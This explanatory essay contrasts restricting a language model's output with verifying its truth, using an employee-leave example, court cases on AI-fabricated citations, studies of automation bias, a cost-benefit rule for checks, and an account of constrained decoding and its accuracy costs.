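# Restricting what an AI model may say and verifying that what it says is true

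## The difference between restricting an output and verifying it

Organisations that deploy large language models can control the output in two ways. They can restrict it by holding it to a format, keeping it to a subject, or blocking it when it contains something forbidden. They can also verify it by checking whether its statements are true and whether its conclusions follow. An output can pass every restriction and still be false, but vendors often sell restriction and verification together as "guardrails", and a buyer can easily mistake the first for the second.

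### How a model produces text, and why fluent text can be false

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness but favouring likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A fifty-word reply takes sixty or seventy rounds.

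The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, points out that training a model to predict the next word does not guarantee that its output is true. The training text mixes accurate statements with mistakes and fiction, mostly without labels to tell them apart.

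Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that even pretraining on error-free text leads to a model that generates errors. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used to sort statements by counting those it gives a probability above some threshold as valid. Where sorting is hard, the model will therefore also make errors in writing. Its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, provided that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities fit its training text reasonably well.

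Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and the person's name gives no clue to which is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

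Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, rather than to generating text one word at a time like autocomplete, since human speakers do that too. Post-training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

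An employer's leave rule is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday. A model can learn grammar from patterns in English, but it can't infer from them that the allowance is 25 days rather than 24, and the rule may never have appeared in its training text. Supplying the staff handbook with the question helps, because the model then has the correct text to work from. But the reply is still a prediction, and it can apply the rule to the wrong person.

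### Two questions about one answer

Suppose an employer sets up an assistant to answer staff questions about leave. The current rule gives 25 days a year to employees with at least two years' service and 20 days to everyone else. An employee with 18 months' service asks how much leave they get, and the assistant replies, "You are entitled to 25 days of annual leave." The reply is polite and on topic, and it is a single sentence with a whole number in it, as the employer's format requires, but it overstates the employee's leave by five days.

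A restriction is any limit on what a model may output, by form, topic or content, whether or not the output is true. The restrictions here permit the output. Verification is checking whether a claim is true, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Here, that means comparing the employee's start date with the leave rule, which the restrictions did not require.

Now add a restriction on content. The employer forbids medical advice, and enforces the ban with a filter that blocks any reply containing the name of an illness. Here are four replies the assistant might generate for the same employee:

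| | True under the leave rule | False under the leave rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | "You get 20 days." | "You get 25 days." |
| Blocked | "You get 20 days. Having cancer does not change that." | "You get 25 days, because staff with cancer get the higher rate." |

The filter treats the two columns alike. It passes both top replies because neither names an illness, and it blocks both bottom replies because each names one. The false reply at the bottom right doesn't reach the employee, but only by chance, since the filter didn't block it for being false.

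The filter also fails by the employer's own standard. Neither blocked reply gives medical advice, so the ban should have let both through. But the filter lets through "Take a week off and the chest pain should pass," which is medical advice that names no illness. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes the same two errors in deployed systems: forbidden outputs get through, often after a user rewords a prompt for that purpose, and permitted outputs get blocked. A filter can easily avoid the first error by blocking everything. Avoiding both is hard, and the paper proves that for some policies, including truth in general, no filter can.

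Blocking more isn't always safer. Amer and colleagues argue that the withheld material may include a warning or remedy that somebody needed. In the table, an employee with cancer asks how much leave they have and can't get the answer.

Even if the filter were repaired to catch all medical advice and nothing else, the top right cell would not change, because "25 days" isn't medical advice. The employer could add a rule against false answers, but enforcing it would require finding out which answers are false, which is verification.

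### Claims and hallucinations

Verification works on claims, meaning single statements that can each be checked separately. Most replies contain several. For example, "You have been here for 18 months, so you get 25 days, and you can carry five of them over" contains three. The first is true and the second is false. The leave rule doesn't mention carrying leave over, so the third can't be judged true or false from the rule. A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown".

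To be checkable, a claim must also include the context a reader needs to interpret it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "standalone proposition" for a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time of speaking. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say when. "You get 25 days" is missing similar context. A checkable version would be something like "An employee with 18 months' service gets 25 days of annual leave under the rule now in force."

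A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers have meant narrower and conflicting things by it. In machine translation it first meant a translation unrelated to the source text. People working on summaries then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and later writers used it for fluent text that was wrong about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how these definitions clash. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

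Their remedy is to name the reference first. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, under a stated policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A vendor's promise to cut hallucinations by 40% means little until the vendor says what it measured them against. For the leave assistant, the reference ought to be the rule in force, which may differ from the copy of the handbook the software searches.

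*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination from Meta, defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, whether or not the output is true. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked, late in 2024, where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, it is wrong, but by this definition it hasn't hallucinated. If a model is given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked what the document says, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris. The broad sense of the word covers both answers, the first because it is false and the second because the document doesn't support it. The distinction still matters for repairs, because declining to answer when unsure reduces hallucination, but an out-of-date model needs newer information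 to answer correctly.

### Truth, support and sound reasoning

The Olympics examples show the difference between a claim being true and a source supporting it. A claim is true if it matches the facts, which for the leave question are the rule in force and the employee's start date. A claim is grounded if a given source supports it, even if that source is wrong. To test for grounding, Rashkin and colleagues propose putting "According to" and the source's name in front of the claim and checking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. They say that this test does not judge factuality and that someone has to assess the source's quality separately.

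Soundness is a property of reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the standard definitions, under which an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true.

An answer can be true even if it cites no source and rests on a false premise. The assistant correctly replies "20 days", but it cites nothing and explains that everybody in the employee's department gets 20. That explanation is false, because one colleague has been there for nine years and gets 25.

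An answer can also be supported by its source without being true or soundly argued. An old handbook page, still in the personnel folder, grants 25 days after one year. The assistant cites the page and answers "25 days". The page supports this answer, and 18 months does count as "more than one year", but the page is out of date, so the answer is false and the argument unsound.

A sound argument always has a true conclusion, because its premises are true and its steps are valid. It can still lack support, as when the assistant reasons from the correct rule and the correct start date to 20 days but cites no document. An argument can be valid without having either truth or support. For example, "All employees get 25 days; you are an employee; so you get 25 days" is valid, but it has a false premise, a false conclusion and no source. A tool that checks only the steps will pass it, so somebody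 still has to check the premises.

These mismatches also appear in measurements. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a method for training models to stick to evidence, names two of them, calling a correct answer that contradicts the evidence a "lucky guess" and a wrong answer that the evidence supports a "grounded error". In *FinFIRST*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave 123 finance questions to 15 configurations of AI models with web search. They scored the sources and intermediate figures as well as the final answers, because scoring only the final answer can't show whether a correct reply rests on proper evidence or just happens to match the expected one. A reply with the right final figure but no support for it does not earn full marks.

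How much an answer's lack of support tells you about whether it is true depends heavily on the questions. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes 64 cases in which a model needed to look something up, built so that the same unsupported answer would be right in one version of the facts and wrong in another. The models gave 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. When a control program made the models fetch the missing evidence, they corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones, which now had support. The result was this clear partly because the available evidence always settled the question.

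*PageRecall* (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions about research literature and checked whether each answer was supported by its own citations. Of the 25 supported answers, 22 were right, as were 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. Withdrawing the unsupported answers would have cut accuracy from 90% to 54%, because a blank scored the same as an error. The sample is small, and the same model wrote and audited the answers, so support and correctness may be more closely related elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason not to read "unsupported" as "false".

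### The main methods

Most restrictions are of four kinds:

- Developers train a model to refuse, using examples of requests it should decline, so that it becomes likely to decline similar ones.
- An operator sets topic rules, which list the subjects an assistant must keep to or avoid.
- Content filters inspect text with a word list or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) and block or mask whatever matches.
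- Constrained decoding acts during generation: at each step the software rules out every token that would break a required format.

Some restrictions may already be in place before an employer does anything. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models, which customers reach over the internet, come with some built-in filtering, while developers who run open models often have to assemble their own.

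Instructions that restrict a model's output can also affect how well sources support what it says. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested several sets of instructions on two small models. Stricter formatting instructions improved data extraction, but adding generic rules to the end of the user's prompt lowered one model's score on a test of citations and content from 26 out of 30 cases to 9.

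The verification methods differ mainly in what they compare the output with:

- Source checking splits an answer into claims and compares each with a document or database.
- Confidence estimation looks for signs of error in the model itself, such as inconsistent answers to related questions or patterns in its internal activity, and yields a probability rather than a verdict.
- Step checking has a person or a second model go through the reasoning line by line.
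- Formal checking translates claims or arguments into logic, so that software can test them by fixed rules.
- Human review puts the output in front of someone who knows the subject and has the time to look.

For the leave question, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the start date with the two-year threshold and catch the wrong number.

### What the word "guardrail" hides

A guardrail is software around a model that inspects its inputs or outputs. It may restrict, verify or do both, and the name doesn't indicate which. *Create your guardrail*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists several "filters" that customers can use. Most restrict harmful content, attempts to manipulate the model, denied topics, listed words or personal information. The last two verify replies, one by comparing them with source material and the other by comparing them with an organisation's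 written rules, translated into formal logic. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS separates the two functions, calling the content and topic filters "binary gates" and the rule checks a "verification layer". Its product page groups them together as "safety, privacy, and truthfulness safeguards".

Other suppliers do much the same. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists response filtering and fact checking as uses of a single component, the "output rail". Microsoft includes its check for source support in a product called Content Safety. Its *Groundedness detection* defines an ungrounded output as one that is "non-factual or inaccurate" compared with the source material, which conflates truth with support from the source.

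Under Amazon's rules, a guardrail needs only one filter. An employer who switches on only the word filter can truthfully tell staff that the leave assistant has a guardrail, but that filter will never block the wrong answer, "25 days". Switching on the source check would help if the personnel folder holds the current rule. If the folder still holds the old page, the answer will pass the check because the page supports it, and the employee will plan five days of leave that they don't have.

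## What happens when unverified outputs are treated as authoritative, and how much checking a task needs

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, and most organisations keep no record of when that happens. If an employee relies on a wrong answer and takes five days too much leave, the only trace may be a later correction to their pay. Courts keep better records. Lawyers' written arguments cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page, so judges can look each one up, and they publish what they find.

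### The record in the courts

A language model can write a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. The parties' names sound right and the volume number is in range, so a restriction on format would let it through. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law at HEC Paris, started collecting court decisions about fabricated citations in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common they were. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

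Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations. One case can involve several filings, each with several fakes, so the number of affected filings is probably higher than the number of cases. The database also omits filings that nobody caught.

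The list is skewed towards the United States, where court records are easier to get. In October 2026, when the list had 2,184 cases, Vaquill (2026), a vendor of legal software, counted 1,492 American ones, 587 of which involved a lawyer. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month, as Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

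The problem may be shrinking. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Some of the fall may be because cases reach the list late. The total rose by 879 between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly figures put only about 700 cases in that period, which suggests that many of the added cases were older. The list also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

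Most fines are small. Langham (2026) counted 58 cases with monetary sanctions in 2026 up to late July, of which 26 fell between $1,000 and $5,000 and two exceeded $50,000. Courts referred 21 matters to disciplinary bodies. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) lists among the largest penalties $109,700 in combined sanctions and costs in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered the faked cases. Courts can also suspend lawyers, as the Ninth Circuit did with two immigration lawyers in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

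How a lawyer responds once an error is discovered also seems to affect the consequences. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Nearly every serious error brought a serious consequence, but serious consequences were much rarer for lawyers who admitted the error promptly than for those who gave misleading explanations or blamed others. This is a correlation in a sample of resolved cases, and smaller errors may be easier to admit.

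Admitting an error is also easier than fixing it. Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted the quotation marks around invented quotations but left the false statements of law.

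### Two legal teams and six invented cases

In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed every lawyer from a case because both sides had cited decisions that did not exist. A lawyer named Tom Withers was suing the city of Aberdeen over unpaid legal fees. In November 2025, the city asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and Withers's lawyers opposed the request. The court could not find some of the cases cited in the briefs.

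In December the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued an *Order to Show Cause* (2025) requiring the lawyers to appear and to bring two copies of each of six decisions. The city's lawyers had cited four of them and Withers's lawyers two. Nobody could produce the copies, and both sides admitted that the citations came from AI output they had not verified. All four lawyers said they first learned from the judge's order that their own filings contained fake citations.

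The same court's *Sanctions Order*, dated 8 June 2026, sets out what each lawyer did. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who was responsible for them under the court's rules.

| Lawyer | Use of AI | Missed check | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's lead lawyer | Research software | Ignored her own firm's rule that lawyers verify its output | $3,500 |
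| City's local lawyer | None | Let the lead lawyer sign for him without reading the briefs | $1,000 |
| Withers's lead lawyer | Drafting program | Did not look up the cases it cited | $2,500 |
| Withers's local lawyer | None | Discussed the substance of the drafts but did not check citations | $1,000 |

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. None of the lawyers who signed these briefs had checked them, although a reader could reasonably have assumed from the two signatures on each brief that two lawyers had. The city's lead lawyer worked under a written policy that required verification, and the judge found that she knew the software was not designed to produce Mississippi cases.

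That lawyer argued that the legal propositions in her briefs were correct, even though the cases cited for them were fake. The judge gave her no credit for being right, borrowing the phrase "stroke of pure luck" from an Alabama court. The Alabama court had reasoned that a lighter penalty for being right would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions to rely on unverified AI. A judge can't tell from a single brief whether a lawyer checks her claims or guesses well, and a lawyer who guesses may be wrong the next time.

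Withers's lead lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. She apologised at the hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents with a Louisiana bankruptcy court. The documents contained invented cases and statutes, and the court sanctioned her in April. She told a reporter "I think it's fair" when asked about the Mississippi penalties, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026).

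The fines totaled $8,000. The judge also barred both lead lawyers from the district for two years, disqualified the local lawyers and sent the order to three state bars. The clients had done nothing wrong, but they lost their lawyers and their March trial date, and had 60 days to find new counsel.

### Who answers for a false output

The person who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. When a company's software gives a false answer directly to the public, nobody has signed it, and companies have tried to use that as a defence.

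In Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024 by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, the airline's website chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that said so. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

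The sum was small and the tribunal handles minor claims, so the decision doesn't bind other courts. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich reached a similar result against Google (LG München I, 2026). In January, a search for a German publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had produced an AI Overview, Google's generated summary of search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The publisher and a related company said the summary had mixed in complaints about firms unrelated to them. The court found that the supposed link to those firms did not come from the web pages Google had used.

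Google argued that sensible users could see from the links that the summary was based on other people's pages, and that they knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this did not relieve Google of liability. The summary made complete sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers usually had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

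The court also found that Google could have checked the summary itself by comparing it with the pages it drew on. It left open whether that duty begins only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not checked. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The order is interim, and Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times reported in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Google maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) cites decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar conclusions about liability under other German laws. The Hamm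 case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system says, a broader conclusion than the Munich court needed to reach.

Neither case concerned an employer's internal assistant, and employment law differs between countries. But an employer whose assistant promised 25 days would probably want to make the arguments that failed here, namely that the software gave the answer and that the right rule was one click away in the handbook.

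### Whether people notice wrong advice

Google assumed in its defence that users know when to check. Experiments on wrong AI advice have had mixed results, which depend a lot on what people are doing when they encounter the error.

Training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep people from relying on wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and use other resources. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points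 after statistical adjustment. The drop was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, since the scores also include the three without them.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who used the assistant also became more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved performance, but accuracy still fell when the assistant was wrong.

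In one experiment, people detected errors fairly well. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had 419 people rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated. On average, participants rated the genuine answers highest and the badly hallucinated ones lowest. A warning that answers might be inaccurate made them more discerning, because it lowered their ratings of the hallucinated answers without significantly lowering those of the genuine ones.

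Those participants' only task was to judge accuracy, whereas the doctors had patients to diagnose and the Mississippi lawyers had briefs to finish. This may explain much of the difference in results, though the experiments also differ in subject matter and in how obvious the errors were. A warning that helps someone who is already rating accuracy may do less for someone who is trying to finish other work.

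Expressing uncertainty can also help, depending on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically non-significant effect. A later experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

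For an employer, this means that having a member of staff review every answer may be a strong check or almost none. A reviewer who compares the start date with the rule will catch the mistaken "25 days", but one who only asks whether the reply sounds right may well miss it, because 25 days is a normal amount of leave.

### How an error gains authority

Errors become harder to notice as people copy them. Suppose the leave assistant replies, "You probably get 25 days, but check with HR." A personnel officer in a hurry types only "25" into the employee's record, because the field only takes a number. The payroll system imports the record, and a manager prepares a staffing report from payroll. When the employee asks again, three documents show 25 days, and they look like three pieces of evidence although they all come from one guess.

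If the assistant can search personnel records, it can then find the entry containing its own error, cite it and drop the "probably". A source check will pass the answer because the entry does list 25.

Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case, made invented citations notorious. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to the case's entry in Charlotin's database, and they contained further bogus citations. The copies matched the brief, so somebody had to consult a source the model had not written, such as the published law reports, to expose the fakes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, chiefly for standing by the fakes after others had questioned them.

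Sometimes a text has authority because of whose name is on it. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises an investigation reported in the *Guardian*, says the judges condemned the practice, though the Court of Appeal refused the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. A court gives weight to a personal statement because it takes the words to be the victim's own, so the statement would have misled the court about who was speaking even if the transcript supported every fact in it.

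A well-known publisher can similarly make an unverified claim more credible. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) describes AI errors in a report from one of the world's largest accounting firms. People who cite such a report will usually name KPMG, and their readers won't learn that a model supplied the claim. Invented references have also entered the scientific literature, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (preLights, 2026) discusses. A scientist who copies an invented reference from another paper without looking it up gives it a second citation, which makes it look better established.

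Errors are therefore easiest to fix when an answer is checked before anyone copies it. At that point only one sentence needs correcting, and its origin is still known. Later, somebody has to find every record and report that repeats the error, and persuade people who have seen it in several places that it was never true.

### When a check pays

Checking every output would be safest, but for some tasks it would use up all the time and money the model saved. How much checking a task needs depends on the probability that the output is wrong, the loss if somebody acts on a wrong output, the share of errors the check catches, and the time and money the check takes.

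Without a check, the expected loss is the error probability times the loss. With a check, you pay for the check and still suffer the errors it misses. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule that a check pays when

error probability × loss × share of errors caught > cost of the check.

Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, a wrong output costs $5,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors for $15 a review. The check saves 2% × $5,000 × 80% = $80 on average, so it is worth doing. If a wrong output costs only $500, the saving is $8 and the check costs more than it saves. The break-even loss is $937.50. The other quantities matter just as much:

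| Situation | Error probability | Loss | Errors caught | Expected saving | Does a $15 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | $5,000 | 80% | $80 | Yes |
| Smaller loss | 2% | $500 | 80% | $8 | No |
| Reviewer who mostly trusts the model | 2% | $5,000 | 10% | $10 | No |
| More accurate model | 0.3% | $5,000 | 80% | $12 | No |

In the third row, an inattentive reviewer costs as much as a careful one but saves an eighth as much. The experiments above are a reason to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, for example by planting known errors, rather than assume it is high.

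The rule is also useful for comparing checks. If five extra days of leave cost the employer $1,000, a $15 human review that catches 80% of errors saves $16 on average, so it is barely worth doing. A program that checks the dates catches nearly all such errors and, once written, costs almost nothing per answer.

The simple rule leaves out false alarms. A check that rejects correct outputs creates work or delay, so its cost should include the share of outputs that are correct, times the false alarm rate, times the cost of each false alarm. If the reviewer in the starting case wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and each rejection costs $100 to sort out, that adds 98% × 5% × $100 = $4.90, and the check is still worth doing. If each rejection costs $2,000, perhaps because it holds up an urgent order, it adds $98, which brings the total cost to $113, more than the $80 saved.

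The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but many are not. If the handbook page is out of date, the assistant will give the same wrong answer to every employee with between one and two years' service. Reviewing each answer would take a lot of work, and reviewers who relied on the same page would miss the error. Checking the page once against the rule in force would catch the error behind all of these answers.

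Whoever decides whether to check an output tends to count only their own losses and overlook harm to other people. Suppose a lawyer expects a $1,000 fine for a fake citation and is sure the court will notice it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that search real case law hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Even at 17%, a check that catches 80% of errors saves the lawyer $136 on average, which is worth far more than the few minutes it takes to look up a case. But with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, the saving falls to $8, and a lawyer who thought only about the fine would stop checking. That calculation leaves out the client who might lose a trial date and the judge who has to hunt for the missing case. Fines and liability rulings shift some of these losses back to the person who could have checked, but only when somebody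 discovers the error.

Some losses, such as a patient's death, can't sensibly be given a price, and an average is a poor guide when a single loss would destroy the organisation. In other cases the law already requires the check. The Mississippi judge, quoting another court, described the duty under Rule 11 as absolute, and the UNC Law Library notes a 2026 change to one state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist. A lawyer there can't defend a fake citation by showing that the check would have cost more than it was likely to save.

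## Forcing an output into a fixed format

A payroll system that imports only numbers can't use a reply written as a sentence. As the model writes, constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the required format, so the payroll system gets a number every time.

The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation in which every value has a name. `{"days": 25}` is a JSON object with one field, called "days". A schema lists the fields an object must have and the type of value each may hold. An object that meets these requirements is schema-valid, but its values may still be wrong.

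### How constrained decoding works

Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are allowed. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two tools for this. Outlines turns the schema into a text pattern and then into a state machine, which tracks the current position in the text and what may come next. XGrammar compiles a grammar and uses a single bit to mark each token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden.

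During generation, the software then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the tokens that could come next without making the text invalid.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
4. It picks a token using the new probabilities and adds it to the text.

The formula for an allowed token is

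new probability = old probability ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* is the total old probability of all the allowed tokens. Suppose the leave assistant has written `{"days": ` for the employee with 18 months' service, and the schema requires a whole number:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | Yes | 60% |
| 20 | 24% | Yes | 40% |
| A quotation mark, which would start a piece of text | 25% | No | 0% |
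| about | 15% | No | 0% |

Here *Z* is 60%, so the right answer, 20, rises from 24% to 40% and the wrong answer from 36% to 60%. The wrong answer is still 1.5 times as likely as the right one, because masking doesn't check either answer against the leave rule.

Masking one token at a time can also change the model's answer. Suppose the schema allows a number or the word "unknown", and the model would start with "25" 90% of the time and "unknown" 10% of the time. After "25", it would nearly always add a condition, such as "if you joined before May", and would stop at the bare number only 1% of the time. Without a mask, the model would write "unknown" in 10% of replies and a bare "25" in 0.9%, so "unknown" would be eleven times as common among the replies that fit the format. But the mask checks only the next token, so it allows "25" and then blocks the condition, and 90% of the outputs are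 a bare "25". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this weakness and explains that methods for avoiding it have to approximate because the exact calculation is intractable.

### What a tighter schema can exclude

For this employee, `{"days": 25}` is schema-valid and false. The employer can tighten the schema:

| What the schema allows for "days" | What it excludes | Wrong answers it still allows |
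|---|---|---|
| Any number | "twenty-five", a missing value | −5, 400, 24, 25 |
| A whole number from 0 to 40 | −5, 400 | 24, 25 |
| Only 20 or 25 | 24 | 25 |

The employer could also add a field for months of service and a rule that 25 days requires at least 24 months. The rule would reject an answer of 18 months with 25 days, but the model could still get the months wrong and write 30 months with 25 days. To prevent this, the employer's software could fill in the months from the personnel record. The schema would then allow only one number of days, so the software would have worked out the answer without the model.

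A tight schema can also prevent a correct answer, for example if the employer raises the allowance to 28 days and nobody updates the schema. A schema with no value for "unknown" makes the model guess when it lacks the facts. *Valid JSON, Wrong Answer* (2026) found this problem in models trained to fill in fields such as whether a flight is refundable. Many training examples contained no evidence either way, and training on them biased the models towards the most common value. Adding an "ambiguous" value to the schema and relabelling those examples cut a measure of prediction error by 21–58%.

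Some tools don't enforce everything in a schema they accept. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid object in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. Developers update these tools often, so an employer who sets a maximum of 40 days in a schema should test whether the current version blocks 400.

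### The constraint tax

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured what happens to accuracy when software enforces a schema. Three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each attempted 1,000 problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Ray ran every problem under five sets of output requirements, which made 15,000 generations. The main comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that has room only for the answer:

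| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer and schema-valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer but schema-valid | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With the schema enforced, a program that discards invalid outputs would have received almost as many right answers as without enforcement, but far more wrong ones, because enforcement turned errors the program could detect into errors it couldn't. Without enforcement, about a fifth of the outputs it accepted would have been right, compared with a ninth with enforcement. Ray therefore recommends reporting validity and accuracy separately.

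The averages combine very different results across tasks and models. Enforcement cut arithmetic accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3%, but few of the correct answers given without enforcement were in valid JSON. When only answers in valid JSON count, enforcement raised arithmetic accuracy from 3.3% to 5.3%. On object-tracking problems, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5% whether or not invalid JSON counted. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement.

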